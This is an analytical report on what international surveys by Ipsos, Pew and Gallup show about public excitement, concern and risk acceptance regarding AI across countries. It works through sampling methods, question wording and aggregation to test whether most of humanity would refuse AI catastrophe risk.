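# What international polls show about public acceptance of AI's risks and benefits

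## The claim to be tested and how opinion polls could test it

International pollsters ask adults in many countries the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI) and compare the answers. Most of the questions are about ordinary life, such as whether products that use AI excite people or make them nervous, and what people expect AI to do to their jobs. A separate dispute is about AI catastrophe risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Both subjects bear on an argument about consent. Companies in very few countries train the most capable models, often called frontier models, but a catastrophe would affect everybody. Critics of the race to build these models say that most of the world never agreed to this, and some imply that it never would. Polls seem to be evidence against that second claim, because people in countries far from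 the leading AI companies are often keener on AI than Americans are.

### The claim and its authors

In its strongest form the claim has five steps:

1. A few countries, in practice the United States and China, build frontier AI.
2. Those countries will take most of the gain from it.
3. Everyone on earth bears the catastrophe risk, whether or not they gain.
4. People do not willingly bear a serious chance of death or subjugation so that others can gain.
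5. Therefore most of humanity would refuse the risk if somebody asked.

Several writers have made parts of this argument. The closest in wording is *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay against a rush to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). It objects that all humanity will share the risks while the benefits go to the United States, China or both. But the essayist might accept some risk in building superintelligence if it were to benefit everyone, partly because it could help against other threats to human survival. On this version of the argument, people object to the current distribution of risks and benefits, and might accept a better one.

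*Nuclear fallacy: why deterrence can't stop AGI arms race*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same imbalance to explain why the race continues. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) It argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's victory more. Only the winner gets supremacy, while the whole world carries the risk of extinction, so each side has reason to treat the risk as a given. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues go beyond equal exposure and expect the effects of highly capable AI to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with long-standing vulnerabilities such as weak state institutions. They mean effects of many kinds, though, and a country can be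 more exposed to job losses without being more exposed to extinction.

A larger group of critics complains that nobody has asked the public. At the AI summit in New Delhi, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) said there that a handful of countries cannot decide the future of AI, according to *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African columnist, built Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* around a remark by the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their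 consent. According to Harris, the heads of the top AI companies privately put the odds at 80% utopia and 20% extinction and are willing to take the bet. He does not name them in that remark, and the 20% is hearsay rather than a measured probability.

Saying that nobody asked the public is different from saying that the public would have refused. A woman who would gladly have taken a bet can still resent that someone else placed it for her, so even very favourable polls would not answer Russell's complaint. Opinion data could, however, contradict the bolder claim that people would have refused. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Business Times, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose". That comes close to predicting a refusal,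 but Bengio was speaking of fifteen governments, including those of the United States and China, and not of the public. Sidley wants a public vote but does not predict the result. He admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper", and pollsters face the same difficulty.

The step about who gains can also be challenged. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites a World Bank report that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. The same article cites a far smaller estimate from the International Monetary Fund, that AI could boost Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over ten years under the right circumstances. Both forecasts are conditional, and neither shows that the gains would be equal. But they do give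 a person in Nairobi or Dhaka reason to expect some gain from AI, and anyone who expects to gain is not bearing the risk only for the benefit of strangers.

### The reply from polls

A regional pattern in the survey data counts against the prediction of a refusal. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws on surveys in more than 30 countries and finds that Southeast Asian publics are consistently the most optimistic, while expectations are lower in North America and Europe. Much of this evidence comes from a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos, whose *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a similar divide, with more favourable views in Asia and Latin America. In the 2025 edition of that survey, 59% of respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks.

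These answers are awkward for the claim. If people in countries that build no frontier AI bear its risks without sharing the profits, one would expect them to be less positive about it than Americans, but many are more positive. Most people in these countries think AI does more good than harm. To conclude that they, and so most of humanity, would not refuse it, one must assume that they had catastrophe in mind when they answered, or would answer the same way if they had. A question about "products and services" gives little reason to assume either.

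The reply also tends to confuse non-developer countries with developing ones. A developer country is one whose companies train the most capable models, in practice the United States or China. Every other country is a non-developer, including Canada and Germany as well as Kenya and Indonesia. Canadians and Germans belong to the regions where Stanford HAI finds low excitement about AI and high nervousness, while China, a developer, has one of the most excited publics in the data. Opinion in the polls therefore differs mainly by region, rather than by whether a country builds frontier AI, and a comparison of Americans with Indonesians cannot substitute for a comparison of developers with everyone else.

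The divide between countries that develop frontier AI and those that don't is clearer among governments than among publics. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as its first signatories. The countries included Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that states in the signatories' position can neither compete seriously in the AI race nor stop it alone, and may end up allying themselves with a superpower in the hope that it will respect their sovereignty if it wins. It proposes a binding agreement among the middle powers. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) disputes the assumption that countries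 of the global south can only be marginal, and argues that India, Singapore and certain coalitions could be fairly consequential in governing catastrophic AI risk. If that is right, what these publics want could make some practical difference.

None of this shows what the publics do want, since a president may sign for diplomatic reasons and a government may stay silent while its voters worry. In the call, the signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards. They also asked that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They did not ask anyone to stop. Speakers from poorer countries made similar points at the UN that month. The Straits Times quotes the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objecting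 to her country's being a mere user of technologies designed elsewhere, which is a demand for a share in shaping the technology. A survey that offers only "accept" and "refuse" as answers will miss people who want AI under conditions.

### What a poll would have to ask

A poll can test the claim only in pieces, because it bundles together four things that people can hold separately.

Polls can most easily ask how people feel about AI, such as whether it excites them, makes them nervous, or brings more benefits than drawbacks. This report counts a favourable answer to a broad question like these as general optimism. International surveys have asked such questions for years, and the poll-based reply to the claim relies on them.

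Pollsters can also ask how likely respondents think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe, and by when. The answer is a factual estimate, however rough, and it need not match how respondents feel about AI. Someone can be delighted with a translation app and still think human extinction from AI is a real possibility.

The claim is about accepting risk, which here means being willing to bear a stated chance of a stated harm in return for a stated benefit. A poll question has to include all three. Someone who would refuse Harris's 20% might accept one in a million, so "would you accept the risk?" has no definite meaning without a number. The highest chance a person would accept is that person's risk threshold. The benefit matters as much. If *The perpetual technological cage* is right about what people object to, fewer people should refuse when the stated gains go to everyone than when they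 go to two countries. A pollster could check this by giving each version of the question to a randomly chosen half of the sample.

The remaining question is who should have the authority to decide: companies, national governments, an international body, or voters directly. Russell's and Guterres's complaints are about this question, and they could be popular even in a country whose people would accept the risk.

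Suppose three people all tell an interviewer that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. The first has never heard anyone connect AI with human extinction. The second has heard the idea and thinks it absurd. The third thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and would accept it for the sake of cures for disease. The survey records the same answer for all three, although only the third has accepted a serious risk. Similarly, some people who say AI makes them nervous may be thinking of their jobs and not be worried about extinction.

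### From interviews to a percentage

A survey interviews a sample, usually of several hundred to a few thousand adults per country, to estimate what all adults there would say. Even when the question is well made, the accuracy of the estimate depends first on how the pollster found the people in the sample.

In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection. For a survey at home, the pollster typically divides the country into small areas and randomly selects some of them, then homes within those areas, then one adult in each home. For a telephone survey, a computer may generate phone numbers at random. Because the pollster knows each person's chance of selection, they can give extra weight to people whose chance was low, such as those who share a home with many other adults. The method is slow and costly, and its results are still skewed when the people who refuse an interview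 differ from those who agree to one.

An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster invites members until the sample has about the right numbers of people by sex, age and region, then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. This is quick and cheap, which is why many surveys across dozens of countries rely on it. But people without internet access cannot be selected, and weighting by age and sex cannot replace the answers of people who never took part. Stanford HAI notes that in one 47-country online survey, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and more highly educated than Nigerians in general.

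The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a sample of 1,000 people who split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, roughly 95 in every 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. The 2025 Ipsos survey interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of about 770 each, for which the formula gives 3.5 points. A comparison between two countries carries the uncertainty of both samples, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between samples of 1,000 may be due to chance, but gaps of 20 or 30 points are far too large for chance to explain. However, the formula assumes random selection and doesn't account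 for other sources of error. A panel that leaves out the rural poor will still leave them out as it grows, even though the published margin shrinks.

Finally, somebody has to combine the national results into one figure for "the world", and there are three common ways to do it. A country average is the plain mean of the national percentages, with every country counted equally. Ipsos presents its headline results as averages across countries. A median is the middle value once the countries stand in order from lowest to highest, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, often reports its international results in this form. A population-weighted result counts each country in proportion to its number of people. Take five invented countries:

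| Country | Adults (millions) | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40% |
| B | 100 | 80% |
| C | 50 | 75% |
| D | 50 | 70% |
| E | 10 | 35% |

The country average is 60% and the median is 70%. Only 556 million of the 1,210 million adults are favourable, however, so the population-weighted result is 46%. All three figures are correct, but the average and median describe a typical country. A claim about "most of humanity" is about people, so testing it requires the population-weighted figure for the whole world, including the many countries where pollsters have not asked the question.

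## What the Ipsos and Pew questions ask and find

The two best-known international comparisons of opinion on AI ask different questions, so their results can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. In spring 2026, Ipsos found that half the adults in an average country were excited by products that use AI. Pew interviewed people during the same weeks and found that in a typical country only about one adult in seven said they were more excited than concerned. The difference matters because the poll-based reply to the claim about refusal relies largely on Ipsos's results.

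### Ipsos asks about each feeling separately

For the 2026 edition of its AI Monitor, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, mostly online. Respondents say whether they agree with a list of statements, three of which supply most of the quoted figures:

- "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited."
- "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous."
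- "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks."

Each statement gets its own answer, so a person who agrees with the first is free to agree with the second as well.

Excitement about AI products varies widely by country. On average across countries, 51% of respondents agree that such products excite them. The share is 83% in China and 79% in India, but 33% in the United States and 26% in Canada. China and the United States, the two developer countries, are 50 points apart.

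Almost as many people say that AI makes them nervous as say that it excites them, and Ipsos notes that these are often the same people. In India 63% say they are nervous, well above the average country, yet Indians are also unusually excited. A newspaper that prints only one of these figures will make the country look either enthusiastic or worried, when it is both.

Americans, by contrast, combine low excitement with high nervousness. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups them with Canadians, Australians and the British, who are all more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Of the 32 publics, Americans are also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Among American workers, 49% say AI has saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across all the countries.

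The statement about benefits and drawbacks comes closest to an overall verdict, because respondents have to weigh one against the other. But it gives them no way to say that the two are about equal. Respondents who think so must either disagree, and look pessimistic, or agree out of politeness, and look optimistic. The statement also measures a judgement about products rather than a feeling. Someone may think that AI products do more good than harm and still worry about them as much as they look forward to them.

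### Pew makes people choose

Pew asks a single question, after a short explanation that describes AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gives speech and picture recognition as examples. The question is how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel", and respondents choose one of three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Like the Ipsos statements about "products and services", this wording does not prompt respondents to think of catastrophe.

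*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the fullest published results, covering 25 countries. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, nearly all by telephone or face to face. In the United States, it surveyed 5,023 members of a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The survey did not include China.

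The median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The median for "more excited" was 16%, and for "equally concerned and excited" it was 42%. (The three do not add up to 100 because Pew takes the median separately for each answer, and because some people gave none.) These are the results for 15 of the 25 countries, in order of concern:

| Country | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | No answer |
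|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 61% | 16% | 1% |
| India | 16% | 39% | 19% | 26% |
| Israel | 29% | 34% | 21% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Japan | 16% | 55% | 28% | 1% |
| Germany | 17% | 53% | 29% | 1% |
| Kenya | 17% | 43% | 31% | 10% |
| Sweden | 22% | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 49% | 32% | 5% |
| Mexico | 13% | 47% | 35% | 6% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 46% | 39% | 2% |
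| Canada | 9% | 45% | 45% | 1% |
| Brazil | 10% | 37% | 48% | 5% |
| Italy | 12% | 37% | 50% | 2% |
| United States | 10% | 38% | 50% | 1% |

The share of people who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. The share who were more excited than concerned varied much less, from 9% in Canada to 29% in Israel, and was not the largest group in any country. The most common answer was usually "equally" concerned and excited. Poushter and colleagues say that this answer led in 15 countries. It had the highest percentage in 18, but its lead in Argentina, Poland and Israel was five points or less, and Pew presumably left those three out because the results were too close.

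In the table, people in middle-income countries are somewhat less worried about AI than people in high-income countries, and about as excited. Nine of the 25 countries are middle-income by the World Bank's classification: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Their median for "more concerned" is 31%, against 36% for the sixteen high-income countries. The median for "more excited" is about 16% in both groups.

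Nonresponse complicates this a little, because only 1% of the sample in the United States gave no answer, compared with 26% in India and 20% in both Nigeria and Turkey. Among Indians who answered, 26% are mainly concerned, 22% mainly excited and 53% equally both. Counting only those who answered in every country, median concern is 34% in the middle-income group and 38% in the high-income group, while median excitement is slightly higher in the middle-income group, at 19% compared with 16%. However, excluding nonrespondents assumes that they would have answered like others in their country. This is doubtful, because in about half of the countries people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, and in several of those countries they were also less likely to answer.

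### Pew's larger survey in 2026

Pew has since repeated the question in more countries. The new survey ran from 8 February to 13 May 2026, overlapping with the Ipsos fieldwork. It added twelve places, including Bangladesh, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand, Malaysia, Ghana and Singapore, for a total of 37, but still did not cover China. Pew counts the West Bank and East Jerusalem as one place.

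The overall result hardly changed in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which gives a median of 37% more concerned than excited and 41% equally concerned and excited. The rise from 34% to 37% does not by itself show whether people have become more worried, because the two medians cover different sets of countries. Israel is the only country surveyed where more people are mainly excited than mainly concerned.

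That last finding complicates any argument that relies on optimism in Southeast Asia, which Stanford HAI describes as the most optimistic region. The 2025 survey covered only one country there, Indonesia, where 14% were mainly excited, slightly below the 25-country median. In 2026 Pew also surveyed Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. The mainly excited did not outnumber the mainly concerned in any of the five countries.

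Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) also makes its own comparison by income, with eighteen countries in each group. The median share of people who are "more concerned" about AI is 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones, while the medians for "more excited" are 14% and 13%. As in the year before, when there were half as many middle-income countries, people in those countries are less often mainly worried about AI but no more often mainly excited by it.

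People in the middle-income countries may worry less about AI partly because fewer of them have heard of it. A median of 28% of adults in these countries had heard nothing about AI, against 9% in the high-income ones. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) reports that only 4% of adults in Bangladesh had heard or read a lot about it. People who have never heard of AI are unlikely to be worried or excited about it, and many of them give the interviewer no answer.

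Pew's question about jobs shows the same thing more clearly. A median of 55% in high-income countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. Around half of this 19-point gap may reflect indecision rather than greater optimism, since 34% in the middle-income countries said they were not sure, compared with 22% in the high-income ones. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it.

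### Four countries on both questions

India makes it possible to see what a forced choice does to mixed feelings. Suppose that *E* per cent of a sample say they are excited and *N* per cent say they are nervous. The share who said both, *B*, must then lie between two limits:

*E* + *N* − 100 ≤ *B* ≤ the smaller of *E* and *N*.

If the excited and nervous shares add up to more than 100%, the excess is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous, so between 42% and 63% agreed with both statements. The share who were excited but not nervous was therefore between 16% and 37%, far below the 79% who were excited overall.

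Pew's Indian figures are consistent with this. An Indian who feels both excited and nervous can agree with both Ipsos statements but must give Pew a single answer, and for many such people the natural one is "equally". That was the most common answer in India, chosen by more than half of those who answered. The 16% who told Pew they were mainly excited are roughly what one would expect, given the 79% who told Ipsos they were excited, once people with mixed feelings have their own category. The match is only approximate, because Ipsos reaches a different section of Indian society, asks about products rather than daily life, and says "nervous" where Pew says "concerned". People who tend to agree with any statement would also raise both of the Ipsos figures but neither of Pew's.

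The forced choice also has a weakness, because an answer of "equally" does not show how strong the feelings are. A student who is both thrilled and frightened by AI could give that answer, and so could a farmer who has barely thought about it and feels neither. Ipsos can separate them, because the student would agree with both statements and the farmer with neither. Separate statements are better for measuring how strong each feeling is, while Pew's question is better for finding out which is stronger.

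In South Korea, neither concern nor excitement predominates. In 2025, 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share of the 25 countries, while 22% were mainly excited and 16% mainly concerned, the lowest level of concern in any of them. In 2026 the "equally" share was still 61%, and 21% were mainly excited. South Koreans are nevertheless among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, with around seven in ten or more saying so, and to widen the gap between rich and poor. Evidently people can expect serious harm from AI without concern being their main feeling, so a low level of concern in a poll like this one isn't evidence that people think AI is safe.

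Brazil's ranking differs more between the two surveys than that of any of the others. It is in Latin America, one of the two regions where Ipsos finds the most excitement and the most belief in net benefits. But Brazilians answered Pew's question almost the same way as Americans in 2025, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, compared with 50% and 10% in the United States. In Argentina and Mexico, the other two Latin American countries in that survey, 13% were mainly excited, the same as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

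Mixed feelings may explain part of this, as they do in India, but in Brazil the result also depends heavily on who answers. Among Brazilians aged 50 and over, 60% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% of those under 35. In the United States the figures were 54% and 47%. Young Brazilians were much less worried than young Americans, while older Brazilians were more worried than older Americans. Brazil would therefore appear more relaxed about AI than the United States in a survey that reached mostly young, connected Brazilians, but not in one of the whole adult population.

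Americans appear wary on both questions, but much more so on Pew's. A third tell Ipsos that AI products excite them, while a tenth tell Pew that they are more excited than concerned. In Pew Research Center's latest American data, from June 2026, 9% are mainly excited, 52% are mainly concerned and 37% are equally excited and concerned.

Ipsos got a similar result when it offered Americans a middle answer on AI's impact on society today. A majority called the impact mixed, 35% negative and 10% positive. So the 10% of optimists is not peculiar to Pew or its way of finding respondents. Most of the apparent optimists in the United States seem to choose "mixed" or "both" when they can. The comparison is imperfect because AI's impact on society is a different subject from one's own excitement about products.

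### What is left of the ranking

Changing the question shrinks some differences between countries far more than others. India and the United States are 46 points apart on excitement in the Ipsos survey. In Pew's 2025 survey, Indians are only 6 points more likely than Americans to be mainly excited, but 31 points less likely to be mainly concerned. The difference in Pew's survey is therefore largely that more Americans are worried.

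The ranking is most stable at its wary end, where the United States, Canada and Australia appear whichever question one uses. Britain is a weaker case because the share who are mainly concerned, 39%, is only slightly above Pew's median. At the other end, India stands out for high excitement in Ipsos and for low concern in Pew, even after excluding people who gave no answer. China's place at the top is based on Ipsos alone, because Pew has not asked its question there.

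The middle of the ranking depends heavily on the question. Latin America looks optimistic in the Ipsos results but not on Pew's question. European countries also split on Pew's question. In 2025, Germans and Swedes were no more likely to be mainly concerned than Kenyans or Indonesians, while Italians and Greeks were as worried as Americans or nearly so. These positions can shift quickly, as in Sweden, where the share of people who were mainly concerned rose by 9 points in a year, to about 40% in 2026. Pew also found that concern and excitement follow national wealth much less closely than expectations about jobs and inequality do. Income predicts fairly well whether people have heard of AI and whether they expect it to cost jobs.

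A third survey, by the polling company Gallup, confirms that the balance between good and bad feelings depends heavily on the question. Gallup also covered 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across them. More adults expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of the 37, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). On Pew's question, in a survey published within a week of Gallup's, excitement exceeded concern in only one of 37 countries. Yet Gallup, too, found high levels of worry in Western countries. The three organisations agree fairly well about where people are most worried, but disagree about whether optimists outnumber pessimists.

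Ipsos's regional averages therefore support the claim that Asia is optimistic about AI, though at least one of the most excited Asian publics is also very nervous. The evidence that poorer countries are optimistic is weaker. Ipsos supports this for Latin America, but Pew, which covers a wider range of poor countries, does not. Both surveys support the more modest claim that people in India, and probably in several other Asian and African countries, are less likely than North Americans to feel mainly worried about AI.

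This weakens the poll-based reply to the claim about refusal, but it does not support the claim itself. Even in the United States and Italy, no more than half of people said in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and in India fewer than one in five did, so critics of the AI race cannot use these polls to show that the world is mainly worried. Their opponents cannot use them to show that the world has weighed the good against the bad and favors AI, because in most of the countries where Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, more people chose that answer than any other.

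## Who was interviewed in poorer countries

Ipsos and Pew differ in whom they interview as well as in what they ask. Ipsos relies mostly on online panels, and it says its samples in 15 of the 32 countries in its 2026 survey are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. Those 15 include 11 of the 12 countries where people are most excited about AI, but only 4 of the other 20. This limitation therefore applies to nearly all the countries whose enthusiasm seems to count against the claim about refusal.

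South Korea is the exception among the twelve, because almost everybody there is online and Ipsos gives no such warning. That it still ranks near the top suggests that sampling did not create all of the optimism, but it does not show how much of the optimism elsewhere would remain with a better sample.

### Checking a sample against the country

Leaving people out of a survey distorts the result only if they would have answered differently. Suppose that half the adults in a country are online, and that 80% of those online say AI excites them. The national figure could be anywhere from 40%, if nobody offline is excited, to 90%, if everybody offline is. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the online survey about the people it missed.

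The evidence suggests that people whom online panels miss are less keen on AI. Ipsos finds that respondents with higher incomes are more positive about it. Poushter and colleagues found that infrequent internet users and less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about it. A sample with too many graduates and city-dwellers will therefore probably make a country look more enthusiastic than it is. This bias is small in Canada or Germany, where most people can join an online panel, but it can be large in India or Indonesia. It therefore distorts comparisons between richer and poorer countries even if Ipsos uses the same method in both.

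The direction of the error depends on the question, though. Pew Research Center found that in many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people more often say they are unsure. An affluent sample could thus overstate both excitement about AI and fear for jobs. It would mainly understate the number of people who have no settled view.

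None of the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey is in the lowest of the World Bank's four groups by average income. Pew Research Center lists the World Bank group of 36 countries, including 28 of the 32, and all are high-income or middle-income. The other four Ipsos countries, Belgium, China, Ireland and New Zealand, are not low-income either. In headlines about optimism in "poorer countries" based on the Ipsos or Pew survey, the term therefore refers to countries such as Mexico and India. Neither survey includes people in low-income countries such as Malawi or Afghanistan.

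### The World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll, which did reach the poorest countries, produced very different results. Gallup runs it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, using probability samples, which can include people without internet access. The 2019 wave covered 142 countries. According to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), the next wave reached 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, including China.

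Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said it would mostly help and 28% said it would mostly harm. Another 22% had no opinion, and 8% did not know or refused to answer. Among the countries in both waves, opinion had barely changed since 2019, when 40% said it would mostly help and 30% said it would mostly harm.

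The regions differed much more. In this table the last column is the remainder, which combines people who said "neither", those who had no opinion and those who gave no answer:

| Region, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43% | 26% | 31% |
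| Eastern Europe | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Central Asia | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Middle East | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 27% |

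These results reverse much of the Ipsos ranking. In all four African regions, more people expected harm than help. In Eastern Africa a majority expected harm, including 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. Europeans were more hopeful than Latin Americans. Southeast Asians, whom Stanford HAI describes as the most optimistic, were no more likely than North Americans to say that AI would mostly help, although fewer of them expected harm.

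Nine of the ten countries where "mostly help" led by the widest margin were high-income: South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. The tenth was China, with 56% to 13%. South Korea had the widest margin, 70% to 15%, so a probability sample asked a different question also supports its place near the top of the Ipsos ranking.

China also accounts for most of the lead that "mostly help" had worldwide. Gallup could not ask people in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about discrimination, so Lloyd's Register Foundation left those countries out when it compared people who had experienced it with people who had not. Opinion in the remaining countries was about evenly divided between help and harm, at 35% to 35% among people who had experienced discrimination and 33% to 32% among those who had not.

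The foundation suggests that people in countries that lead in a technology tend to like it because they stand to gain most from it, while people in late-adopting countries are only customers and may feel the disruption more than the benefit. This explanation fits China but not the United States, the other developer country, where only 32% of people expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm. Religion may partly explain the American result. Among Americans who called religion an important part of their daily lives, 25% said AI would mostly help, compared with 43% of other Americans. The worldwide difference was similar, and it remained among people who had both internet access and education beyond secondary school.

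Gallup also asked people whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver, which comes closer to measuring acceptance of risk than any question in the Ipsos or Pew surveys. Worldwide, 27% said yes and 65% said no. No more than 45% said yes in any country, including South Korea, where 70% thought AI would mostly help the country. People can evidently expect a technology to do good without trusting it with their lives, though the danger from a driverless car is far smaller than that of an AI catastrophe.

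The poll is a poor guide to opinion today because both waves took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its description of AI could be interpreted in almost any way. A farmer in Uganda who had never used a chatbot was probably judging robots. Still, Gallup gave Ugandans and Finns the same description, and judging by the order of the regions, poverty does not seem to make people keen on AI.

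### How much difference the internet makes

The 2021 wave can also be used to estimate how far off an online survey would have been. Among people with internet access, 44% said AI would mostly help and 26% said it would mostly harm, compared with 28% and 32% among people without access. Schooling alone did not explain the difference. Among people with no more than primary education, 34% expected AI to mostly help, but this rose to 43% among those in the group who had internet access.

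Let *w* be the share of adults whom an online survey can reach, *R* the percentage of them who give a certain answer, and *U* the percentage who would give it among everyone else. The true national figure is *wR* + (1 − *w*)*U*, while the survey reports *R*. It is therefore too high by

(1 − *w*) × (*R* − *U*).

With the worldwide figures, *R* − *U* is 16 points. If 95% of a country is online, the error is less than 1 point. In Southern Asia, only 31% of people had used the internet in the previous 30 days, so the error is 0.69 × 16, or about 11 points. The same difference in attitude between connected and unconnected people would hardly affect a survey in Sweden, but it would make attitudes in Southern Asia look noticeably more favourable than they are.

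This is a rough estimate. The 16-point gap partly reflects where connected people live, since many of them are in China and Europe, and it may be wider or narrower within any one country. The formula also assumes that an online panel represents connected people well. People who sign up for surveys may be keener on technology than other internet users, which would make the error larger. Internet use has spread since 2021, which would make it smaller. But even an error of 20 points would not close the 46-point gap in excitement that Ipsos found between India and the United States.

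The poorest people are also the hardest to reach online. In 2021, only 22% of people in low-income economies had used the internet in the previous 30 days, up 2 points in two years. Among Southern Asian women with no more than primary education, the figure was 10%. However, internet access doesn't fully explain differences in opinion. The foundation reports that even in high-income countries with widespread internet access, people with low incomes were warier of things like bias in AI-driven assessments. Ipsos's finding about income is consistent with this.

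An online survey can include people without internet access. Pew Research Center (2025), for example, interviews some members of its randomly recruited American panel by telephone. Doing the same in dozens of countries would be expensive, which is presumably why few organisations try.

### Gallup returns in 2026

The newest data from probability samples come from Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which Gallup is running with Microsoft in more than 140 countries. Gallup released results from the first 37 countries in September, and Chalfant reported that the public leaned positive in all but three.

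The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না* (in English, "64% of people in Bangladesh do not know about AI") describes how Gallup conducted its survey. Gallup chose people aged 15 and over at random, including a thousand in Bangladesh, and interviewed them in person, by telephone or online between April and July. Unlike Ipsos and Pew, it surveyed low-income countries, among them Malawi and Afghanistan. The 37 countries also include Kenya, Comoros, Nigeria, Ghana and Egypt. Only three of the 37 failed to show a positive balance of opinion on AI, so at least three of the six African countries named here must have shown one. In 2021, by contrast, every African region leaned towards expecting harm from AI.

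The two surveys behind this large apparent change in mood put their questions about attitudes to different groups of people. In 2021 interviewers explained what AI was and then asked everybody about it. In the new survey, respondents who have not heard of AI skip the questions about attitudes, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Prothom Alo reports that 64.2% of Bangladeshis had not heard of AI, so Gallup's results on attitudes there can describe little more than a third of the population, which is probably better educated and better connected than the rest. In 2021 people without internet access leaned towards saying AI would do harm, while people with access leaned the other way. Dropping the least informed respondents could therefore turn a negative national balance into a positive one without anybody changing their mind.

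Poll results also depend on which feelings count as positive. In GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*, Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, calls the prevailing emotions "overwhelmingly positive" and says curiosity is the most common. But people can be curious about a technology without accepting it for themselves or their children.

Gallup found that awareness and use of AI do not guarantee optimism. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". So although Bangladeshis who are online are probably keener on AI than those who are not, that difference is no reason to expect Bangladesh to become keener as more of its people go online.

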